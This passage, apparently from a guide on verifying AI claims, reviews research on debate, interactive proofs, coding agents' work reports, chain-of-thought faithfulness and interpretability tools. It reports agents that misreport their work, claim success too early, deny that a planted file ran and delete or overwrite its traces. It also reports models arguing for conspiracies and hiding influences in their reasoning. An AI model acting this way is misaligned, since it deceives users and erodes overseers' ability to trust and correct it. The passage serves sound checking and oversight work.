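*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments in which AI helped people classify text. When people had to spot deceptive writing, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions, including a display that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting contains no information about the text, so better decisions alone don't prove that an explanation's content helped. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. A team could do this in an afternoon with twenty claims that include a few deliberate errors.

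### Showing the case for and against

To counter misleading one-sided explanations, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write two explanations of every claim, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people still did no better than when they were shown passages instead.

One of their examples suggests why. The true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The explanation against it cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one spacecraft had visited. It also cited Neptune's 14 known moons as contradicting the claim of more than 13. A careful reader would notice these errors, but a model that must argue for a falsehood will sometimes produce a better argument. The reader then has two confident explanations and has to check the source to choose between them.

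More capable models and longer exchanges have given somewhat better results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words. The topics were scientific and technical developments unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life. The experimenters arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The five human experiments produced 507 judgments in total.

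Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Judges who dealt with a single AI adviser did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The adviser argued for the wrong answer in half the runs, far more often than a good model errs in ordinary use, so the comparison puts advisers at a disadvantage. With a weighted vote among several judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

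These are real gains for people who started out misinformed, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. The rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was nowhere near statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it doesn't establish that the benefit carries over. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be chance. A team that wants to replace the human judge with a weaker model can't assume that debate will help that model.

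A lighter version is to show the AI's two most likely answers without any argument. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that this can direct people to the relevant part of the material, which they can check themselves. The suggestions also misled people on some questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Some of these were matters of taste, such as judging humour, and others were long nested logical expressions. In both cases the checker can verify little, because there is either no fact to look up or too much to work through.

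Opposed explanations therefore seem most useful for finding out what to check. If one side says that the extra library loans came from the new search page and the other says that both branches had just reopened after repairs, the checker knows to look up the reopening dates, which settle the matter regardless of which side wrote better.

### Letting the checker ask questions

Questioning an AI system directly may help a checker more than reading a fixed text, because the questions can go straight to the doubtful points, but a model can argue fluently for any position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. They told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The conversations moved average belief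 substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth.

People who had talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI. This shows that feeling well informed after a conversation is poor evidence that the model's claim is true. However, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary conversations mislead people, because an assistant at work normally has no instruction to deceive.

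Zhang and colleagues, whose model of repeated checks came up in the discussion of claim records, propose a stricter rule for such conversations, under which only checks that the person carries out count as evidence. They treat the dialogue as an interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. The verifier can't reproduce the prover's reasoning but can run tests that a false claim is likely to fail. Here the AI system is the prover and the person is the verifier. Asking the AI to clarify something may help the person decide what to check next, but the AI's answer is not itself evidence for the claim.

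In their conference-schedule example, the organiser notices that a speaker named Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and asks the AI whether Lee can attend both. If the AI replies that it has taken care of this, the organiser still doesn't know whether Lee can. The organiser can find the conflict by comparing the two entries with the original records, whatever the AI says.

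The model also gives each check a weight. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it properly, and c the lowest chance that the person does it properly. Then a false claim passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the evidence must reach 20. If a properly done check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person does the check properly 90% of the time, then q̄ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and six passed checks are enough.

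Evidence from weak checks accumulates very slowly. Suppose a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements and the organiser checks requirements at random. At the same 90% reliability, q̄ is 0.991, and the organiser would need more than 300 passed checks. Going through all 100 requirements once, or having a program do it, would be quicker.

Random checks do have the advantage that the AI can't steer them. An organiser who checks only what comes up in the conversation may never get to the broken requirement. Zhang and colleagues therefore reserve a fixed share of the checks for random draws from the full list and use the rest to follow up suspicions. This is easy to do without the mathematics.

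The proposal has not yet been tested on people, and it applies only where a claim is definitely true or false and the checker can estimate how often a check would expose an error. When those conditions don't hold, a checker can accept wrong answers more often than right ones. In the simulations with AI verifiers, one model working on a set of very hard exam questions accepted 32% of the prover's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. It had asked questions and received answers, but it probably could not check those answers.

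### Matching the evidence to the claim

A sensible default is to show passages first, keep the full source one click away and offer an AI explanation only on request. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool along these lines, the CSIRO group's SCILIRE, which extracts data from scientific papers into a table. For each entry, it can show the three closest paragraphs with matching words in bold, and a signal of how closely the entry matches the source text. The user has to ask for an AI explanation.

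In four case studies, scientists used the tool over several rounds while the model learned from their corrections. Checking time fell from 13 minutes per paper to 3 in environmental studies and from 11 to 3 in biochemistry. It rose from 6 minutes to 7 in agriculture and from 6 to 9 in medical manufacturing. It's unclear from these figures how much the passages helped, because the model's output and the users' experience changed at the same time. The studies also didn't plant errors to test whether the scientists would catch them, so some of the time saved might have come from less careful checking.

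The table below adapts the default to different kinds of claim. Only the first two rows are based on a direct comparison, using human checkers, of full sources, passages and explanations.

| Kind of claim | Show first | Add | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from a source, such as a place or figure | The closest passages, with matching words marked | The full source, for any claim the checker would reject | Irons and colleagues: similar accuracy with all three kinds of help on short answers |
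| Summary or list drawn from a source | The full source | Passages as places to start reading | Irons and colleagues: full text beat explanations, but its lead over passages was not significant |
| Absence, such as "no study has found this" | The search terms and the complete list of results | A search that the checker runs | Reasoning only: passages cannot show that something is missing |
| What a program does | A test that the checker can run | The lines of code responsible | Fok and Weld's argument |
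| Calculation or step in a proof | The step with its inputs | A separate solution, with any disagreement marked | Zhu and colleagues, with AI raters |
| Meeting a full set of requirements | The complete list and the original records | Some random checks besides the suspicious ones | Zhang and colleagues, in theory |
| Disputed cause or recommendation | The best case on each side, with passages for both | The data that would decide between them | Carro and colleagues: modest gains from debate, without the passages |

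## Checking an account of code, or of an agent's own work, against the record

A description of a code change is easier to check than most claims, because the checker can look at the change itself. Version control keeps both the old and the new code, and a program can list every line that differs between them (the diff). If a producer writes that a change adds tests, the checker can look for them in the diff. An agent's account of its own work can often be checked too, since coding agents usually log the commands they run, the output and the files they change. The hard part is finding the piece of the record that bears on the claim, because an agent can pass hundreds of real tests and still be wrong about what it delivered.

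### How often descriptions and code disagree

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents in public projects. They gave each one three marks between 0 and 1. Scope compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. File type records whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, really changed. Task type records whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. The overall score is

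s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

and anything below 0.61 counts as a bad mismatch. Suppose a description is about the right length (0.8) and suits the task fairly well (0.7), but it mentions tests and the change touches almost no test files (0.2). The score is 0.24 + 0.08 + 0.21 = 0.53, so the pull request gets a flag. With 0.4 for file type it would have reached 0.61 and escaped. The formula takes no account of what the code does, so a description that promises retries could score well on a change that removes them.

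The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand to check its accuracy. Precision was 0.74, so about three-quarters of the flagged pull requests were real mismatches. Recall was 0.55, so the score found only slightly more than half of the real mismatches.

The published rates imply that 42 of the 600 pull requests were clear mismatches. The score flagged 23 of them and missed the other 19, which made up 3.3% of the 569 pull requests it passed. If the same share of passed pull requests in the full collection were mismatched, the true rate would be about 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, and low scores were more common among them than in the full collection. But the true rate could well be double the 1.7%, not counting descriptions that were only partly wrong, which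 the researchers treated as matching here.

They also sorted 432 partly or wholly wrong descriptions by type. The most common type, at 45.4%, was the "phantom change", where the description describes something that isn't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. The association between mismatched descriptions and rejection held when Gong and colleagues controlled for the size of the change, the number of files, the type of task and the agent. It doesn't establish that bad descriptions make reviewers trust agents less, because abandoned work could explain both the mismatch and the rejection. An agent that announces a plan, opens a pull request and then stops will leave a description of changes that don't exist and nothing worth merging.

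The figures for individual agents make this more plausible. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and projects accepted only eight of those 234. For the other four agents together, projects accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of unflagged ones, a much smaller gap. Merged pull requests took longer on average if they were flagged (55.8 hours against 16.0), and Gong and colleagues describe the difference as wasted time. But those are hours of waiting, and reviewers left fewer reviews and comments on the flagged pull requests.

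None of this shows whether agents describe their changes worse than people do. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared the two using samples from 33,596 agent and 6,618 human pull requests. Agents scored higher on messages for single commits (a median of 0.72 against 0.68) and slightly lower on descriptions of whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). The scores measure how similar texts are in meaning. The pull request score compares the description with the commit messages, so an agent that repeats a false commit message in its description would score well. The results therefore indicate how well agents summarise, but not whether agents or people make more false claims.

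A benchmark with seeded errors gives a better idea of what a language model can catch. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, had a model rewrite accurate commit messages so that each contained one error, such as the wrong file name, "remove" in place of "add", or a false purpose. Six open models from 2024 and 2025 then judged about 20,000 altered messages and 32,000 accurate ones. On average they caught 64% of the mismatches and passed 86% of the accurate messages. (The abstract gives these two rates the other way round, but the paper's own breakdown by type of error fits only this reading.)

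When mismatches are rare, a false alarm rate of 14% means that most flags are false. If 20 of 1,000 descriptions are wrong, these models would catch about 13 of them and also flag about 137 accurate ones, so about one flag in twelve would be right.

The models caught 73% of wrong file paths on average, but only 47% of wrong purposes. In one case, the altered message claimed that removing a debugging line would improve monitoring, when the real reason was that the line could cause a bug. The diff showed the line being removed, and the best-performing model accepted the message under all four ways of asking. Newer models would presumably do better overall, but the diff often doesn't show why a change was made, so the checker also needs the bug report or request that led to it.

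### Checking one pull request

Suppose the library's search page fetches cover images from a supplier's server, which sometimes fails to respond. An agent submits a pull request described as "adds retry logic with tests, public interface unchanged". The description contains three claims, and a reviewer can test most of their content by asking four questions.

| Question | How to answer it | What a good answer leaves open |
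|---|---|---|
| Is the diff empty? | Open the list of changed files | Whether the changes concern retries |
| Did test files change? | Look for them in the same list | Whether the new tests concern retries |
| Do the public signatures differ? | Compare the functions that other code can call, before and after | Whether those functions still behave as they did |
| Does a test fail when the new code is removed? | Restore the old program file, keep the new tests and run them | Whether the tests cover the failures that happen in practice |

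The first two checks take seconds and catch the most obvious phantom changes. Gong and colleagues recommend checking first for an empty diff, then for a description that is too short for the amount of code and for leftover template text such as "[WIP]" (work in progress).

A function's signature is its name, its inputs and the type of result it returns. Suppose other parts of the site call *fetch_cover(book)* and the new version is *fetch_cover(book, attempts)*. If the second input is required, every existing call breaks and the claim that the interface is "unchanged" is false. If it is optional, existing calls still work, and whether the claim is true depends on what the producer meant by "unchanged". The behaviour can also change while the signature stays the same. For example, a function that used to give up after five seconds may now try three times and keep the reader waiting for fifteen.

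The last question is the most useful, because it can reveal a mismatch between the account and the code that a passing test suite can hide. For example, a test might use a stand-in for the supplier's server that sends the cover at the first request. That test would pass with both the old and the new code, so it gives no information about retries. A proper test makes the stand-in fail twice before sending the cover. This test fails when the old file is restored, because no cover arrives, and passes with the new file.

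The checker should also read the failure message. A test may fail on the old code only because it uses a function the old file lacks, which wouldn't show that retries work. A final trial on the real page, with the supplier's server blocked for a few seconds, shows whether the page uses the new code.

That trial is worth doing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The agent had made the edit, but the search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default never applied.

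### Checking an agent's report of its own run

When an agent has worked alone for an hour, its closing report is often all the person reads. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real coding sessions where a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.6% of those, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. That share grew over time, but the growth was not significant when editor and command-line sessions were analyzed separately. The count includes only problems that developers noticed and complained about in the chat.

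Yang and colleagues took one report from each of several hundred randomly chosen sessions, rather than waiting for complaints, and compared its claims with the log up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or that went beyond what the log established, and 57 contained three or more. Their later figures imply that about one in five of the claims they could settle was unfaithful to the log. The average report had only about six claims that could be settled, few enough for a person to check all those that matter.

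Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated the results of work the agent had actually done. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request was tracking a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the requested change never reached the pull request. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version. A third tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung on the next try.

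*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends first listing everything the agent claimed about what it did, what works and what it verified, including claims made in ticked checklists and commit messages. The list should leave out honest hedges such as "I couldn't verify this". Each claim then needs its own evidence from the record.

| What the agent reports | What to open | What to compare |
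|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | The full output of the last test run | How many tests ran, failed or were skipped, and whether any file changed afterwards |
| "The bug is fixed" | The steps that produced the bug | What happens when someone repeats them on the delivered version |
| "Pushed" or "deployed" | The version identifier at the destination | Whether that version contains the fix |
| A count or measurement | The saved file or output it came from | A fresh count |
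| "The cause was X" | Runs with and without X | Whether anything else differed between them |

A program returns an exit code when it finishes, normally zero for success and another number for failure. Exit codes help find failed commands quickly, but they can mislead. If an agent sends the output of a test command through a filter, the exit code it gets back may be the filter's. Filtering can also hide the result. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent kept only the line of a code checker's output stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". That line didn't show whether the check had found any problems, and a later run found a formatting error.

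The order of edits and tests also matters. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the agent had never run the version it delivered. A checker can catch this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last test, or more safely by rerunning the test on the delivered file.

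The checker should then start from the log and look for errors, timeouts, failed commands and deleted files that the report leaves out. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents worked in folders containing a file that a program could load by mistake in place of the software module it needed. The file ran in 62 trials. The agents showed some awareness of the risk during 46 of them but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. One agent claimed that the file had never run, although an independent audit had recorded 19 runs.

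The state of the folder afterwards was not reliable evidence either. Some agents deleted or overwrote the trace that the file left, and one wrote its own report where the trace would have been. The log should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit it. It should also come from the system that runs the agent, because a log written by the agent would be another account that needs checking.

### What the measured rates mean

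Rates of false reporting depend heavily on what researchers count. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had done the task. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail ones. Because most tasks succeeded, these false claims occurred in only about 6% of all conversations. The chance that an agent's "done" is false is far lower than 45%.

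In telecoms, only 3% of failures came with a claim of success. The simulated customer there could check the result independently, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. Advani treats this only as a promising sign, because telecoms was the only such setting and its tasks also differed in other ways.

*AgentSWE* uses a different measure, the number of runs with at least one test case where the delivered agent's account of its work contradicted the logs or files. This happened in 13 of the 33 runs in which an agent delivered a modified agent. A run with more test cases has more chances to fail on this measure.

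Developers also publish tests of their own models in system cards. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of coding work at a rate of 4.6%, against 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is a second-hand account of a company's test of its own products, but a large improvement is believable. Such an improvement would make Yang's 37% somewhat dated, because Tang and colleagues describe the sessions behind it as almost entirely the work of Claude models, from January to April 2026. The *AgentSWE* examples come from October 2026. It would be unwise to rely on the 4.6% figure for other models or other kinds of task.

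A second AI system can do some of the comparison if the checker has it examine each claim for specific kinds of error. Advani's AI judges read whole transcripts and were little better than chance at telling false successes from real ones, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Confident closing language swayed them. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, the report and the log and asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it missed 40% of them. When they had it check the claims one by one for the kinds of error they had found in earlier cases, it missed 13%, and false alarms fell from about 4% of the sound claims to 2%. The same researchers built the detector and labelled the reports, so the labels may share some of its mistakes.

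Errors found late take time and effort to resolve. After a user challenged a false claim, resolving it took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The mean agent time was 12.7 minutes because some cases took much longer. These figures exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking between messages.

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if agents made more modest claims. For the plugin that hung, Yang and colleagues suggest a report that gives the successful test, mentions the stand-in and adds that startup in the real program remains to be checked. Such a report takes no longer to write, and the user knows what to try next. Teams that penalise false claims should also watch for agents that avoid them by reporting almost nothing. One agent in the study claimed to have added a help message in seven places but had finished only six. A useful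 correction keeps those six on the list and marks the seventh as unfinished. If the agent withdrew the whole list, the checker would have to find every place again.

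## Checking an explanation of why a model behaved as it did

A log can show that an agent deleted a file, but not why the underlying model chose to delete it. With ordinary code, a checker can look for the line responsible. A language model is a neural network, which computes its output from billions of numbers set during training, and reading those numbers reveals almost nothing about why it made a particular decision. The checker can ask the model for its reasons, but the model may give a plausible answer that doesn't reflect how it made the decision.

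Suppose a library uses a language model to sort readers' requests for new books. The model rejects a book on growing tomatoes and explains that the library already owns 14 gardening books. The explanation is plausible, because the number is right and the reason makes sense, but it is faithful only if the number affected the decision. The model might reject every gardening book, even for a library that owns none.

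*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who took this as GPT-4's reason would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. More generally, explanations that people judged factually correct and coherent were no better guides to the model's other answers than other explanations were. Reading an explanation carefully therefore can't replace testing it against the model's answers to related questions, even for readers who avoid the common tendency to over-rely on fluent explanations.

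### Predicting the model's next decisions

If an explanation gives the model's real reason, it should help someone foresee what the model will do with similar inputs. Chen and colleagues call this property counterfactual simulatability, a counterfactual being an altered version of the original input. The library could test it in four steps:

1. Write 20 new requests that resemble the original but differ in things that might matter, such as the subject, the price or the number of similar books the library owns.
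2. Run the model on all 20 and keep its decisions hidden.
3. Show someone the original request and decision without the explanation, and ask them to predict the 20 decisions.
4. Show them the explanation and ask again.

The requests have to be new because the explanation usually gives away the original decision. The result is the gain:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the person gets 12 of 20 right at first and 17 of 20 with the explanation, accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, a gain of 25 points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the gain by the largest possible gain, here 40 points. The result, 0.625, means the explanation removed 62.5% of the errors. This division makes comparisons between easy and hard sets of cases fairer.

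Twenty cases is a small sample. Suppose the explanation corrected five wrong predictions and made no correct ones wrong. If each of those five changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, there would still have been about a 6% chance that all five helped or all five hurt.

The gain might also come from reading any sensible reason. As a control, the library could give other people a plausible made-up explanation, such as "gardening books go out of date quickly". If they get 15 right, only 10 of the 25 points depend on the model's own explanation. The library needs both comparisons, because a false explanation can also lower accuracy and make the real one look better than it is. Chen and colleagues used a harsher control: they made the model justify the answer it had not chosen. Predictions based on its normal explanations matched its later answers 83.4% of the time, against 38.2% for the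 forced ones. This shows that the test can separate very bad explanations from ordinary ones, which is easier than detecting a slightly wrong reason.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in age. The models included GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other AI models made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions by between 3.8 and 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the largest possible gain.

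Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Across the five families they compared, these replacements produced between 88% and 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did. They see the remainder as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. That may be right, but most of the gain seems to come from a good reason for the answer, whichever model gives it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no such self-knowledge when they trained two small models to predict the effects of changes to a prompt. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

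An average gain can hide explanations that mislead. In Mayne's study, between 5% and 15% of a model's explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle.

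Explanations may help people predict a model's behavior much less than they help AI predictors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Two AI judges gained about 15 and 31 points on average in a larger set of tests, but part of that gain may come from the judges declining to predict less often when they had explanations.

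The result also depends on which questions are used. Before they saw any explanation, Hong and Roth's participants were right 36% of the time on one kind of altered question and 82% on another, which left little room for an explanation to improve their accuracy on the second kind. A producer who picks the questions can influence the result, so the checker should pick them.

Even a large gain doesn't establish that the explanation is faithful. Libraries own many books on popular subjects such as gardening, so "we already own several" will predict most rejections of gardening books even if the model rejects any book on gardening. The two reasons lead to different predictions only for an unusual request, such as a gardening book for a library that has none. Such a request may never come up in real use, so the checker has to create one.

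### Changing what the explanation names

The checker can change the number of gardening books from 14 to 0, leave the rest of the request as it was, and run both versions many times, because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the model rejects the original in 27 of 30 runs and the edited version in 3 of 30, the number of books affects its decision. If it still rejects the edited version in 26 of 30, the explanation is probably wrong.

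Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, guesses at the cause and runs 5 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misdescribed a function in an animation script. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds the second input, so inputs of 10 and 2 give a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma answered 2 to 9.

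The script called the two inputs "max" and "min". Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b". That edit alone doesn't show whether the meaning of the names or their length caused the error. But "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while the longer names "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The best explanation is that names suggesting a range caused the error.

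Thirty runs are enough to detect a difference that large, but not a small one. If the true rate is 50% for both versions, chance alone will make the two results differ by 13 points or more about a third of the time. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged if the rate moves by at most 15, and they leave out everything in between. Because many of the agent's written explanations are probably partly wrong, they rely on the measured effects of the edits instead.

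A detail can be enough to cause a decision even if changing it alone has no effect. Suppose the model rejects any book on a well-stocked subject and also any book more than ten years old. If the tomato book is twelve years old, the model will still reject it after the checker lowers the number of gardening books, although the original number would have been enough to cause the rejection by itself. The checker can find this out by changing the number and the book's age together.

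If the model accepts the tomato book when the library has no gardening books, the number of gardening books matters for this request, but the edit doesn't show how. The model might reject a book whenever the number is above zero, which is not what a reader would understand by "already owns 14". Trying 1, 5 and 30 would help show whether it does. None of these edits would show what happens inside the network.

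### Planting a hint and reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can omit something that influenced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. Researchers test for such omissions by deliberately introducing a known influence.

In one common test, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher reads the reasoning to see whether it includes the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose the hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the reasoning includes it as a reason in 28 of those 40. The disclosure rate is then 70%. The other 60 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

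Turpin and colleagues used planted hints in 2023 to show that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic applied the method in 2025 to reasoning models, which produce long chains of thought, and found that those chains also omitted the hints.

*Lie to Me* (2026), a more recent study, examines the reasoning separately from the answer that users see. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers, so a checker who reads only the answer would miss many of the hints that the reasoning mentions. Keyword searches are a crude measure because a model can mention a hint without admitting to following it.

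The grading method also changes the results. *Lie to Me* rates 69.7% of reasoning as faithful overall when Claude Sonnet is the judge, and 82.6% when the grading combines text patterns with another model. For hints that appeal to the user's opinion, the two methods differ by 43 points. The ranking of the models stayed the same, so these tests are more useful for comparing models than for deciding how far to trust one.

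Good results with hints may not carry over to other questions. In the library example, a model that admits to following a professor's hint could still give the wrong reason for rejecting a book. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved performance by 35 points in tests with hints but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Mayne and colleagues point out that hints also sway newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to grade. They quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the company conceded that it had no workable test dedicated to faithful reasoning.

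### Descriptions of the model's internal state

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of relying on the model's own account. It is difficult to turn these numbers into words and then check that the words are accurate.

An early method described single neurons, the units that make up a network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the method's automation to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who applied it to GPT-2 in 2023. A model reads the passages where a neuron is most active and writes a label, such as "words for fruit". To score the label, a model uses it to predict how active the neuron will be at each word of other text. The closer the predictions are to the real activity, the higher the score.

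This is the same prediction test, and it has the same weakness. Suppose the neuron really responds to items on shopping lists. If fruit appears mostly on shopping lists in the test text, the "fruit" label will score well, but it will fail on an article about orchards. Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't distinguish what a neuron does from something that merely correlates with it. Researchers later used the same kind of labelling for features, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons.

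Changing a feature gives stronger evidence. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have produced that answer if the feature had not represented the state. The features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the model, and analyzing each prompt took a lot of human work.

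Newer methods are meant to avoid that work by training a language model to read activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that take another model's activations and a question about them, and answer in ordinary language. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, so something the oracle doesn't mention may still be in the activation.

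Natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

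Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The trained systems reach 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. "Third book from the left on the top shelf" lets a librarian fetch the right book but doesn't tell anyone what the book is about. Even a false description could work if the librarian knew which book people usually described that way. A high score therefore shows that the text carries enough information to rebuild the activation, but not that its statements are true.

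Fraser-Taliente and colleagues know that the descriptions can be wrong, so they checked them in other ways. Rewording a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against a hidden code between the two copies. The descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading were right more often about broad themes than about details such as names and quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were also more likely to be true.

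They also edited the descriptions and used the difference between the original and edited versions to alter the model's state. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", replacing "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse instead changed the rhyme about half the time. The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the instructions showed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more likely, even though the edit didn't include a number to choose.

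Šekrst and Geld accept that the altered state influenced the choice, but argue that it need not be a belief about rewards. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. They make the same objection to Anthropic's evidence that models silently suspect they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs. But a state that responds to artificial wording, without any suspicion, would show the same pattern.

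Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these tools help explain ordinary behaviour. They gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better when it also had output from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or labelled features than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the behaviour and the detail that the edit would change, but seldom connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated an explicit causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Three of the four researchers had also worked on natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

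The tools have helped in other settings. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an implanted motive is easier to find because it shows up as something foreign to the conversation. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually a detail already in the prompt, and the tool has to show which detail mattered.

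### What each test costs

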